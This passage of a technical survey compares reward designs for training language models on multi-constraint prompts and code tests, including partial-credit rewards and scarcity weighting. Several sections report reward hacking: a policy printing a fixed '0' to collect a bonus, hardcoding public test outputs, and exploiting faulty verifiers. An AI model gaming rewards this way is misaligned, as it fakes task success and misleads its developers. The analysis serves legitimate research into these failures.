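| RVPO | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

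Every method lost performance late in training, and RVPO usually lost the least. Its advantage was smaller at the best checkpoints, and negligible for the 3B model. GDPO had lower best scores than the weighted sum at 7B and 14B, so normalising rewards separately did not by itself improve results here. A single overall judgment did slightly better than RVPO at the end of the 7B runs.

GDPO may do poorly partly because it loses the criteria's weights, such as 1 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Multiplying a yes-or-no verdict by a weight and then dividing the result by its standard deviation cancels the weight. In a single 7B run that applied the weights after normalisation, GDPO ended at 0.213, compared with 0.026 without this change and 0.204 for RVPO. One run per setting is weak evidence, but restoring the weights may account for as much of the improvement as the soft minimum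 does.

RVPO is also sensitive to $\beta$. In the main 7B runs, $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 2 during training. In the single-run search used to choose this schedule, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 instead ended with a score of 0. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule on the medical task itself, without a separate development set, although the chosen schedule also worked at 3B and 14B.

In single 7B runs, RVPO scored higher than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and context awareness but lower on communication and instruction following, which suggests that the policy traded the last two for the first three. On tool calling, where the rewards were for correctness and format, RVPO learned the format faster than GDPO, but final accuracy was nearly the same, at 71.9% for both with the 1.5B model and 80.4% against 80.7% with the 3B model.

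Because the soft minimum gives more weight to low scores, a faulty verifier could have too much influence on training. To test this, Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half the verdicts on one criterion while training the 3B model. The criterion's influence on the advantage rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the exact minimum, compared with 1.2 times under RVPO. The errors were random, so the test doesn't show how RVPO responds to a verifier whose mistakes a policy can learn to exploit.

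## When partial credit beats all-or-nothing reward

A response that meets every constraint earns 1 under both the all-pass and the pass-rate reward, so if the constraints are compatible, a policy that always writes such responses maximises both. The choice between the two rewards still matters because they change the policy differently during training, and training usually stops before the policy reaches that maximum.

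With partial credit, a model can start learning before its first full success, as with the four composting responses. But the all-pass reward measures what the user asked for, while the pass-rate reward can be higher for a policy that never fully complies than for one that often does. Suppose one policy always writes responses like A, which meets three of the four constraints, while another meets all four 70% of the time and none otherwise. The pass-rate reward averages 0.75 for the first policy and 0.70 for the second.

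### How a middling response can stall training

Partial credit can also slow training down. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training. A response gains more when its reward is high and when the policy already generates it often, because it then contributes to more updates. A common response with a middling reward can therefore gain more probability than a rare perfect one.

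Their mathematical model has one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. The policy is a linear softmax policy. Each response $y$ has a fixed vector of features $\phi(y)$, training adjusts a vector of weights $\theta$, and the probability of the response is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\phi(y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_z e^{\phi(z)\cdot\theta}} .$$

The exponent $\phi(y)\cdot\theta$ is the response's score. For the main theorem, the responses are unrelated (their feature vectors are orthonormal), so raising one score leaves the others unchanged. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in very small steps, with no sampling. Each score then changes at the rate

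$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(y)\cdot\theta = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. The bracket is the response's advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

In one of their simulations, the policy has five possible responses. The best earns 1, a middling one earns 0.8, and the three bad ones each earn −1. The average reward at the start is 0. The table gives the initial rate of change of each score, and what that rate would be if the middling response earned −1.

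| Response | Starting probability | Rate, middling reward 0.8 | Rate, middling reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Middling | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With a reward of 0.8, the middling response's score grows eight times as fast as the best one's. Because probabilities add up to 1, the best response at first becomes less likely, even though it has the highest reward. The policy soon produces the middling response almost every time. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best response is so rare that its score hardly changes. In the simulation, training then stalled, and it stalled for longer when the best response started out rarer. When the middling response earned −1 instead, the policy moved straight to the best response.

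The reward variance collapses after the policy has settled on one response, so low variance at the start doesn't cause the stall. The initial variance is 0.82 when the middling response gets a reward of 0.8 and only 0.19 when it gets −1.

The theorem compares two training runs that start from the same policy and differ only in whether the middling response earns its middling reward or the lowest one. Shang and colleagues prove that the first run can take longer than the second by any amount of time if the best response is rare enough at the start. If its starting probability is $p$, the first run needs at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ time to bring the average reward close to the maximum, and the second needs at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly, only about doubling when the best response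 becomes 10,000 times rarer. The first bound is a minimum, so the real delay may be longer.

The formal conditions are also narrow. They require the bad responses together to have at most 10% of the starting probability and the best response less than about 1.4%, so the policy must produce the middling response at least 88% of the time before training begins. The simulation stalls even though it starts well outside these conditions.

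### When a partial success leads to a full one

In a real language model, an update that makes response A more likely also makes near-copies of A more likely, including one that has a different sentence opening and meets all four constraints. Shang and colleagues extend the theory to related responses using the inner product $\phi(y_{\text{best}})\cdot\phi(y_{\text{middling}})$, which measures how similarly the policy represents the two responses.

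If the inner product is negative, every gain for the middling response makes the best one less likely. Training then stalls for longer than with unrelated responses, and from some starting points it never reaches the best response. If the inner product is positive, gains for the middling response also make the best one more likely, and under some further conditions on the features, the middling reward causes no such delay. If the two responses are similar enough, partial credit can even be necessary, because a policy that earned the lowest reward for the middling response would make the best one less likely too and never recover.

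Two responses with the same pass rate may therefore not be equally useful to reward. Response A reads like a compliant response with one slip. A response that starts every sentence with "Add" could meet the same three constraints, but making it more likely would strengthen the habit that constraint (d) forbids.

GRPO also differs from the exact gradient in the theory because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which amplifies rare successes and could shorten a stall. If 95 of 96 responses meet one of two constraints and the last meets both, the last response gets an advantage of about 9.7. But the policy still has to produce that response before GRPO can amplify it.

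### Training on pairs of constraints

Shang and colleagues apply the theory to constraints by treating full compliance as the true goal. Under that goal, a response that meets one of two constraints is worth 0, but partial credit scores it as a middling response.

Suppose the policy meets an easy constraint 60% of the time and a difficult one 2% of the time, independently, and each constraint is worth 0.5. The average reward is 0.31. The 58.8% of responses that meet only the easy constraint have an advantage of 0.19 (again before division by the standard deviation). Fully compliant responses have an advantage of 0.69 but make up only 1.2% of responses. Weighted by frequency, the responses that meet only the easy constraint receive more than 13 times as much reinforcement as the fully compliant ones.

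That push can raise or lower full compliance, depending on what the policy learns from it. If the policy learns the easy constraint as a separate skill and meets it 99% of the time, full compliance rises from 1.2% to 2%. If it instead learns ways of writing that satisfy the easy constraint but break the difficult one, full compliance falls.

Shang and colleagues tested the two rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They added the same two IFBench constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, then built further datasets with other pairs of constraints. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only for meeting both. Training lasted 1,000 steps, with 96 responses per prompt.

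When the policy initially met one constraint noticeably more often than the other, it could end up meeting only the easier one under partial credit but could learn to meet both under the all-pass reward. When the two constraints started at similar rates, both rewards tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B showed the same patterns.

In the Qwen3 experiment where the all-pass reward did better, the policy learned both constraints in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU computations are not perfectly repeatable. A developer who needs both constraints and can run training several times might still choose the all-pass reward, since a policy that learned only the easier constraint would also be useless to them.

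The large groups also helped. If 1.2% of responses are fully compliant, a group of 96 contains at least one 69% of the time, but a group of eight only 9% of the time. At the group sizes common in work on constraints, the all-pass reward would have had far fewer successes to reinforce.

With other pairs of constraints, the policy quickly learned both under partial credit, even though it again met one far more often than the other at the start. Under the all-pass reward, it learned some of these pairs about as fast and failed to learn others, often because it almost never met both constraints at the start. A gap between the starting rates is therefore a sign that partial credit may fail, but it doesn't reliably predict failure. Shang and colleagues reported only the pairs they considered representative of the several they tried, so their experiment shows that partial credit can stall but not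 how often.

### Comparisons on mixed constraints

Ordinary training sets mix many kinds of constraint, and on these the two rewards have mostly produced similar results. Yamashita and colleagues used both as baselines for their own method. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the instruction-following sets IFM5 and MulDimIF, and two sizes of Qwen3 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They ran each of these settings with three random seeds. For MathIF, they trained Qwen3-0.6B and reported no spread. The table shows the percentage of prompts with full success, which on MathIF means a correct answer that also meets every constraint. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

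| Test | Before training | All-pass | Pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5 | 27.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 |
| MulDimIF | 57.3 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
| MBPP, 4B | 62.40 | 66.53 ± 0.31 | 66.60 ± 0.53 |
| MBPP, 0.6B | 30.00 | 41.47 ± 0.95 | 42.47 ± 0.64 |
| MathIF, thinking disabled | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| MathIF, thinking enabled | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

In the first four rows, the pass-rate reward is ahead by at most one point, about as much as scores vary between seeds. This is surprising for IFM5, where the pass-rate reward initially produced an update for nearly three times as many groups as the all-or-nothing reward. Many of those extra updates evidently did little to improve full compliance.

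If partial credit mainly helps when full success is rare, its lead should grow with the difficulty of the prompts. The results support this only weakly. On MulDimIF, the two rewards score about the same at the easiest of the four difficulty levels (95.3% for all-pass and 95.2% for pass-rate). At the hardest, the pass-rate reward leads by 2.6 points, but the standard deviation of its score is 2.4. On IFM5, its lead is largest, at 2.9 points, for prompts with three constraints, and only 0.7 points for prompts with five, where full success is rarest.

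MathIF with thinking enabled is the clear exception. The pass-rate policy met every constraint in 70.5% of cases and solved 38.8% of the problems, compared with 41.9% and 27.1% for the all-pass policy. With thinking disabled, the pass-rate policy again met all the constraints more often (76.0% vs. 55.7%) but solved fewer problems (27.1% vs. 31.4%), and the joint scores were almost equal. Partial credit may have allowed the pass-rate policy to earn reward for meeting constraints even when it got the maths wrong.

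The policy succeeded about 6% of the time before training in both modes, so its starting success rate can't explain the difference between them. An eight-point gap on 420 test problems is also unlikely to come from the choice of problems alone. It could still come from an unlucky all-pass run, a serious possibility given how much the outcome varied in Shang and colleagues' experiment.

Other comparisons on constraints also conflict. In the ScopeIF experiments, the pass-rate reward beat the all-pass reward by about three to four points on average, but AdvancedIF found the all-pass reward better.

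### When full success is almost impossible to find

Yamashita and colleagues also built a task in which random attempts almost never succeed. The policy completes a program for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise. A correct program prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. The policy fills three slots, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. Only two of the $(59 \times 3)^3$, or about 5.5 million, possible programs are correct. Sixty tests check the program on the numbers 1 to 60.

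The experiment used three pairs of divisors, including the standard 3 and 5, with five random seeds for each pair. The goal was a 90% probability of writing a correct program. The all-pass policy never reached this goal within 512,000 sampled programs. Choosing at random, it had about a one-in-six chance of writing even one correct program in that many samples, and without one it had nothing to learn from. The pass-rate policy reached the goal in seven of the 15 runs.

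The runs with the divisors 3 and 11 show how training with partial credit can stall when a policy is close to passing every test. Only one number up to 60, 33, is a multiple of both. After 153,600 programs, the pass-rate policies passed 98.07% of the tests on average, but they passed the test for 33 only 0.03% of the time. Failing that test lowers the reward by only one sixtieth. Partial credit was the only one of the two rewards that got the policy to start learning, but it often left the policy failing one test.

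### Unit tests as constraints

In code generation, a unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. A set of tests gives a verdict vector, just as a set of constraints does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared partial credit with all-or-nothing reward on 3,521 training problems and 403 test problems, mostly from programming competitions. They kept all other settings the same, including 16 programs per problem and 768 updates.

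The experiments used GRPO for three models and repeated one comparison with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems the policy solved with a single program and the percentage for which at least one of 16 programs passed every test.

| Model and algorithm | One program, all-pass | One program, pass-rate | 16 programs, all-pass | 16 programs, pass-rate |
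|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first under the pass-rate reward, but the all-pass run caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, possibly because GRPO's division amplifies small differences between partly correct programs. By the end, the two GRPO policies solved almost the same training problems. Given 16 attempts at each problem, both policies solved 2,650, both failed 774, and only one of the two solved the other 97.

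With 16 programs, the all-pass reward is about two points ahead in all four comparisons. For the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the all-pass policy solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate policy missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate policy solved. Chance could easily produce that difference, though four gaps in the same direction are a little more convincing than one. Partial credit may reduce the variety of programs a policy writes for one problem, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

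Changing the partial credit did not help much either. Giving more weight to difficult tests left the DeepSeek model at 40.4% with one program and 55.3% with 16. Using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the all-pass reward for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as using the all-pass reward throughout. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a switch did help, but the policy in that experiment almost never succeeded at the start. The DeepSeek model probably succeeded often enough not to need the pass-rate reward first.

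### Why passing more tests can mean less progress

The pass-rate reward did provide finer feedback. Among groups whose rewards differed, 77.5% had at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore examined whether the reward's updates pointed in a useful direction.

They took 392 problems for which none of the 16 programs passed every test, and got a correct program for each from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then made one small update to the policy using the group's pass-rate advantages, which hardly changed the correct program's probability. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, the probability rose noticeably under either reward. Separate updates from single programs showed that, within one group, some programs made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled when combined.

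In one problem, a program must compute, for each element of a grid, the product of all the other elements modulo 12345. One program used very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error that needed a small correction. The pass-rate reward was higher for the first program, even though it needed a complete rewrite.

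To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label the failed programs as either fixable with small changes or wrong in their approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 36.5% of those, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. Repeating the analysis with other instructions and a second judge gave between 28.8% and 37.4%. In most of these problems, the best fixable program passed at least as many tests, so the pass rate is somewhat informative about progress, but not very reliable.

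Partial credit may be more reliable for constraints on a text than for unit tests. The unit tests all check the same program, so one small bug can make most of them fail, and a program built on a hopeless method can still pass most of them. A word limit and a keyword are separate requirements, and a response that fails one of them often needs only a local edit. This is a reason not to apply the results on code directly to prompts like the composting one, especially when the remaining constraint is easy to repair. Constraint (d) is more like the programming case, because fixing a violation can mean rewriting much of the response.

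### A bonus for programs that merely run

Partial credit is more harmful when a policy can earn it without attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write in less common programming languages, usually with a reward of 1 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. In two runs with Qwen3-4B and Lua, they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced wrong output.

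The policy learned to collect the 0.2 bonus, and reward from the bonus rose faster than reward for correct programs. The policy often labeled an answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the two runs with the bonus scored 13.3% and 15.6%, against 24.8% without it. On a separate benchmark they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, against 23.0% without it. The benchmark result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two other runs without the bonus, listed among the tests of training settings, scored only 19.9% and 21.6%.

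A short calculation shows why printing "0" was attractive. Suppose a serious attempt is correct with probability $p$ and crashes with probability $q$, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its expected reward is $p + 0.2(1-p-q)$, while a program that prints "0" safely earns 0.2. The serious attempt is worth more only if

$$p > \frac{q}{4} .$$

If 10% of serious attempts are correct, printing "0" pays better as soon as more than 40% of them crash.

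This flat bonus differs from a pass-rate reward in two ways. First, a program that passes nine of ten tests and one that passes none both earn 0.2, so passing more tests doesn't raise the reward until the program passes them all. Second, the bonus is available on every problem for something that none of the tests checks. Under a pass-rate reward, printing "0" earns credit only for the tests whose correct output is "0". The result is therefore evidence against rewarding an easy by-product of the task, not against pass-rate rewards in general.

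The same trick can work on pass rates, though. If the answer to a problem is always "True" or "False", a program that prints "False" every time may pass half the tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for passing only the public tests, which appear in the prompt. The policy was then likely to write the expected outputs of those tests directly into its program.

### Choosing a reward from the policy's starting point

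A developer can check several of these conditions before training by sampling groups of responses and looking at the verifiers' verdicts. The all-pass reward is reasonable when many groups contain both full successes and failures. It is also safer when some constraints are much easier than others, or when partly successful responses would need a complete rewrite to pass. Partial credit is more useful when full successes are very rare and most failures need only a small edit to comply. If the policy meets all the constraints at similar and reasonably high rates, the choice probably matters little.

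The average success rate is a poor guide to how many groups will contain both successes and failures, because it can hide large differences between prompts. Yamashita and colleagues' untrained policy had an average success rate of 27.1% on IFM5. If it had succeeded at that rate on every prompt, over 99% of groups of 16 would have been mixed, but fewer than a fifth were. Counting the mixed groups directly is therefore better.

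Partial credit can also make more of a difference when there are more constraints, because full success becomes rarer. With only one constraint, the two rewards are identical. A pass-rate reward reflects some of the value of a near miss if a person can repair the response, but not if another program would reject it.

These conditions vary within a dataset and change as the policy improves, so one fixed reward is unlikely to suit every prompt throughout training. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that adapt to the prompt and the stage of training. A simple version could give partial credit on a prompt until the policy's groups regularly contain full successes, then switch that prompt to the all-pass reward.

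## Why easy constraints crowd out difficult ones

Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can leave a policy meeting only the easier of two constraints. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in prompts with up to five constraints, calls it exploration bias, and attributes it to two causes. First, the usual reward counts the constraints a response meets, so meeting an easy constraint adds as much reward as meeting a difficult one, and the policy can raise its reward by improving on whichever constraints are easiest. Second, the policy rarely meets the difficult constraints at the start, so training has few of those successes to reinforce and most of the early signal comes from the easy constraints.

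A short calculation shows which constraints count as easy in this sense. Suppose the policy meets a constraint with probability $p$, and training can change that probability without affecting the other constraints. The push towards meeting the constraint is then proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

the slope of $p$ with respect to its log-odds. The push is 0.25 for a constraint that the policy meets half the time and about 0.02 for one that it meets 2% of the time. It is also about 0.02 at 98%, because almost every response then gets the same verdict. The constraints that dominate early training are thus the ones the policy meets fairly often but not reliably.

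Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on IFTrain, a set of training prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues created, and compared its accuracy on each type of constraint before and after training. They sorted the types into easy, medium and difficult by starting accuracy. The easy types improved consistently, while the gains on medium and difficult types varied widely. Some types with very low starting accuracy hardly improved.

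This contrast is partly arithmetic, because a constraint type that starts at 90% can gain at most ten points, so gains on easy types can't vary much. The types that started near zero and stayed there are better evidence, because they had the most room to improve.

### Two measures of imbalance

Zhang and colleagues measure the imbalance within a prompt in two ways. The first, Variation of Instruction Accuracy (VIA), is the variance of the success rates $P_1, \dots, P_K$ across the prompt's constraints. It is high when the policy nearly always meets some constraints and nearly always fails others.

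The other measure, Variance of Synergy Accuracy (VSA), concerns pairs. For constraints $j$ and $k$, the synergy is

$$S_{jk} = \frac{P(c_j = c_k = 1)}{\min(P_j, P_k)},$$

which is the share of the rarer constraint's successes that also meet the other constraint. VSA is the variance of $S_{jk}$ across all pairs, leaving out any constraint that no response meets.

In the composting group, the success rates are 0.75 for length, 0.5 for the keyword, 0.5 for the bullet points and 0.25 for the opening letters, so VIA is about 0.03. Both responses that use the keyword correctly are within the word limit, so length and keyword have a synergy of 1. Length and bullet points also have a synergy of 1, for the same reason. Only one of the two responses with the keyword also has three bullet points, so keyword and bullet points have a synergy of 0.5. The three pairs that include the opening letters score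 0. These six scores give a VSA of about 0.20.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether imbalance matters when the average success rate stays the same. They pooled responses from 15 models to AdvancedIF prompts, repeatedly drew groups of 128, and kept only groups with a constraint-level accuracy within 0.01 of 0.68. Among these groups, higher VIA and higher VSA were each associated with lower prompt-level accuracy.

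A relationship like this is almost inevitable for VIA. If a policy meets each of two constraints 68% of the time, independently, it meets both 46% of the time. If it meets one 96% of the time and the other 40%, the average is still 68%, but it meets both only 38% of the time. The test also used a fixed pool of responses from different models, so it can't show that reducing the imbalance during training would raise full compliance.

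Low imbalance doesn't guarantee full compliance either. Suppose four responses each meet three of four constraints, and each misses a different one. Every constraint has a success rate of 0.75 and every pair has a synergy of 2/3, so both measures of imbalance are 0. Yet no response meets every constraint.

### Paying more for rare successes

Zhang and colleagues' scarcity-aware reward gives more credit for constraints that few responses in the group meet. If $p_k$ is the share of the group that meets constraint $k$, response $i$ earns

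$$r_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{i,k}\,(1-p_k) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{P}_i|}\sum_{(j,k)\in\mathcal{P}_i} (1-S_{jk}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_i$ is the set of constraint pairs that the response meets, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. A response that meets no pair gets nothing from that term. The training loop already has all the verdicts, so computing the weights costs almost nothing.

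In the composting group, the first term weights length at 0.25, the keyword and the bullet points at 0.5 each, and the opening letters at 0.75.

| Response | Weights earned | First term | Advantage | Advantage, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.3125 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.25 + 0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.1875 | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| D | 0.25 + 0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.58 | 0 |

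C's one difficult success now counts as much as B's two easier ones, and C's advantage rises from −1.41 to −0.58. The update still makes C less likely, but by less. If C had also stayed within the word limit, its advantage would have been +0.30, compared with −0.58 under the pass-rate reward, so in this example one rare success and one easy one are enough to make a response more likely.

The second term rewards responses for meeting combinations of constraints that are met together less often than separately. If many responses meet the keyword constraint and many meet the bullet-point constraint, but few meet both, those few earn a bonus. In the composting group, only A earns one, for meeting exactly that pair. But B, C and D already tie below A, so the bonus only widens A's lead, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this, leaving all four advantages unchanged.

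The second term is flawed because it averages over the pairs of constraints a response meets, so meeting an extra, easily combined constraint can lower the average. Suppose a prompt has only the length, keyword and bullet-point constraints, and the group has eight responses. One meets all three, one meets only the keyword and bullet-point constraints, three meet only length and keyword, and three meet only length and bullet points. With $\alpha = 2$, the value in the main experiments, the response that meets all three earns 0.96, while the one that breaks only the word limit earns 1.45. The first term alone would rank them correctly. Dividing by the total number of possible pairs instead of the number met would fix this.

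### Producing the first successes

Weights can't help with a constraint that no response in the group meets. Its weight is 1, the maximum, but it multiplies a verdict of 0 for every response, so the constraint doesn't affect the differences between rewards. If the policy meets a constraint 1% of the time, no response meets it in 85% of groups of 16. RVPO's penalty for uneven results also gives no signal in these groups.

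Rare successes remain at a disadvantage even when they occur. Under the first term, the push from the earlier calculation becomes $p(1-p)^2$, which is largest for constraints that the policy meets a third of the time. A constraint met half the time still gets about 6.5 times the push of one met 2% of the time, compared with 13 times under equal weights.

Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the policy on successful examples before reinforcement learning, a stage they call Behavioral Bootstrapping.

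1. Measure the policy's accuracy on each type of constraint in the training prompts, and select the types below 50%.
2. For each selected type, take prompts that contain it and sample 32 responses to each.
3. Among the responses that meet the selected constraint, keep the one that meets the most other constraints.
4. If none of the responses meets it, add a sentence to the prompt asking the policy to focus on that constraint first, and sample again.
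5. Collect up to 100 examples per type, then fine-tune the policy on them for one pass.

This produced 900 examples, all written by the policy itself, so the stage makes the policy's rare behaviour more common and doesn't import answers from a stronger model. *RISE-RL (2026)* instead gives guidance during reinforcement learning. It counts how many responses in a group miss each criterion, multiplies that count by the criterion's importance, and uses the highest-ranking criteria as feedback. A criterion that every response misses can therefore still influence training.

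### Results with both stages

The main experiments used 45,374 IFTrain prompts, each with three to five constraints, and trained for at most 400 steps with groups of 16 responses. The table shows strict prompt-level accuracy on IFBench and IFEval, and the average of four accuracy scores on each turn of Multi-IF. The standard reward is the number of constraints met.

| Model and training | IFBench | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
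|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 18.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 55.2 | 44.2 |
| Standard reward | 35.1 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 59.2 | 46.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then standard reward | 39.2 | 88.3 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then scarcity-aware reward | 44.3 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 62.9 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.7 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| Standard reward | 39.5 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 55.9 |
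| Fine-tuning, then standard reward | 43.1 | 91.2 | 84.7 | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then scarcity-aware reward | 48.4 | 92.9 | 86.5 | 69.3 | 56.6 |

On IFBench, the two changes together raised both models' scores about nine points above what the standard reward achieved. The standard reward alone produced nearly two thirds of the smaller model's total gain, so exploration bias slowed learning but didn't prevent it.

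Adding the fine-tuning stage lowered the first-turn Multi-IF score by 2.9 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. The scarcity-aware reward more than made up the loss for the smaller model, but the larger model still scored 1.5 points lower than with the standard reward alone. The larger model's third-turn score also fell, from 57.7 to 56.6, when the scarcity-aware reward replaced the standard one.

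During training, VIA and VSA fell fastest with both changes, and the policy's responses stayed more varied than under the standard reward. Both changes also brought large gains over the standard reward in several difficult categories, including length and copying text. Every model scored 0% in one category, which IFTrain labels "new". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extremely difficult constraints, such as copying the words between two character positions.

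Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on constraint types with accuracy below 50% worked better than using only those below 10% or including every type, and that 100 examples per type generally worked better than 500. With $\alpha = 0$, which removes the pair term, the policy still clearly outperformed the one trained with fine-tuning and the standard reward. Results changed little up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and were best at $\alpha = 2$, so the flaw in the pair term evidently didn't cancel its benefits on these prompts.

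The scarcity-aware reward also helped with groups of 8 and 32 responses. The model learned faster with the largest groups but may have over-optimised, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to excessive rewards for rare constraints. The weights can't explain much of this, because the largest weight for a constraint that at least one response meets rises only from 0.94 in a group of 16 to 0.97 in a group of 32. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more. If one response succeeds and the rest tie, its advantage rises from 3.9 in a group of 16 to 5.6 in a group of 32, regardless of the weight.

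Every run with the scarcity-aware reward followed fine-tuning, so the reward's effect without fine-tuning is unknown. The experiments also lack an all-pass run for comparison, and they report only one score per setting, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

### Other ways to weight by difficulty

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, arrived at nearly the same weights while training agents to complete tasks across services such as email and calendars. After supervised fine-tuning, their agent already met most of the easy criteria but often failed to complete the whole task. They gave each criterion the weight $0.01 + (1-p_k)$ and divided by the sum of the weights, so a perfect response always earned 1. The division doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but it makes the reward easier to read during training.

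With these weights, the agent's score on an evaluation set started at about 0.63, against 0.68 with equal weights. It moved ahead around step 50 and reached about 0.76 against 0.67 by step 140. This is evidence for the reweighting itself, since there was no pair term. The practical gain is less certain, because the whole reinforcement learning stage added an average of only 1.2 points over fine-tuning across eight benchmarks, and *CompoWorld* gives no benchmark results with equal weights.

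Other methods favour constraints that distinguish responses well, which may not be the ones least often satisfied. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. POW3R weights criteria by the contrast between responses, and DIVA weights them by the variance of their scores. For yes-or-no verdicts the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that pass, so DIVA would give the opening letters in the composting group the same weight as the word limit.

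Yazdani and colleagues' own method borrows from the theory of school tests. A small network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the overall quality that best explains the verdicts on a response. On difficult medical and science criteria, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO with fixed weights, based on one training run per method. It assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. The composting group doesn't fit this assumption, because the only response that meets constraint (d) fails all the others.

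### When a constraint is rare for the wrong reason

A scarcity weight depends only on how often the checker passes a constraint, so it is as high for an easy constraint whose checker rejects good responses as for a difficult one. Zhang and colleagues treat their checking programs as fully accurate. But if the checker for constraint (d) counts a bullet point's dash as an opening letter, the constraint appears to be rarely satisfied, and the policy can get the high weight most easily by leaving out the bullet points, as C does.

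Wrongly accepted responses can do more damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors a policy can trigger may ruin it. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The damage depended on how often the policy initially produced the trigger and how much advantage the trigger gave. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that the policy didn't exploit the "python" trigger when it worked only half the time.

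These experiments didn't use scarcity weights, but the weights would probably make such errors easier to exploit. If the checker for a difficult constraint wrongly passes one response in a group of 16, that response gets a weight of 0.94. The weight shrinks towards 0 only as the pass rate rises, and by then the policy has already learned to exploit the error.

A constraint that no response can meet is harmless on its own, because every response gets the same 0. Two contradictory constraints do harm under the scarcity-aware reward, which gives more for whichever constraint fewer responses meet. Suppose a prompt asks for a two-entry JSON object and bans commas, as in the earlier example, and each response meets exactly one of the two constraints. The pass-rate reward gives every response the same score. But if 15 of 16 responses contain valid JSON, the scarcity-aware reward gives the highest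 score to the one with broken JSON. Once broken JSON becomes more common than valid JSON, valid JSON scores higher. Training therefore pushes the policy towards breaking each constraint half the time.

Limits on the weights reduce some of these risks. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) pools similar criteria across prompts and raises the weights of groups that the policy fails more often than average. It caps each adjustment and preserves the order of importance, so a frequently missed optional criterion can't outweigh a comparable essential one. The paper also notes that changing weights can't fix a badly worded criterion. If a medical criterion says to "consider" the patient's location when it should say to ask for it, a response can still earn credit by remarking that guidelines vary by region.

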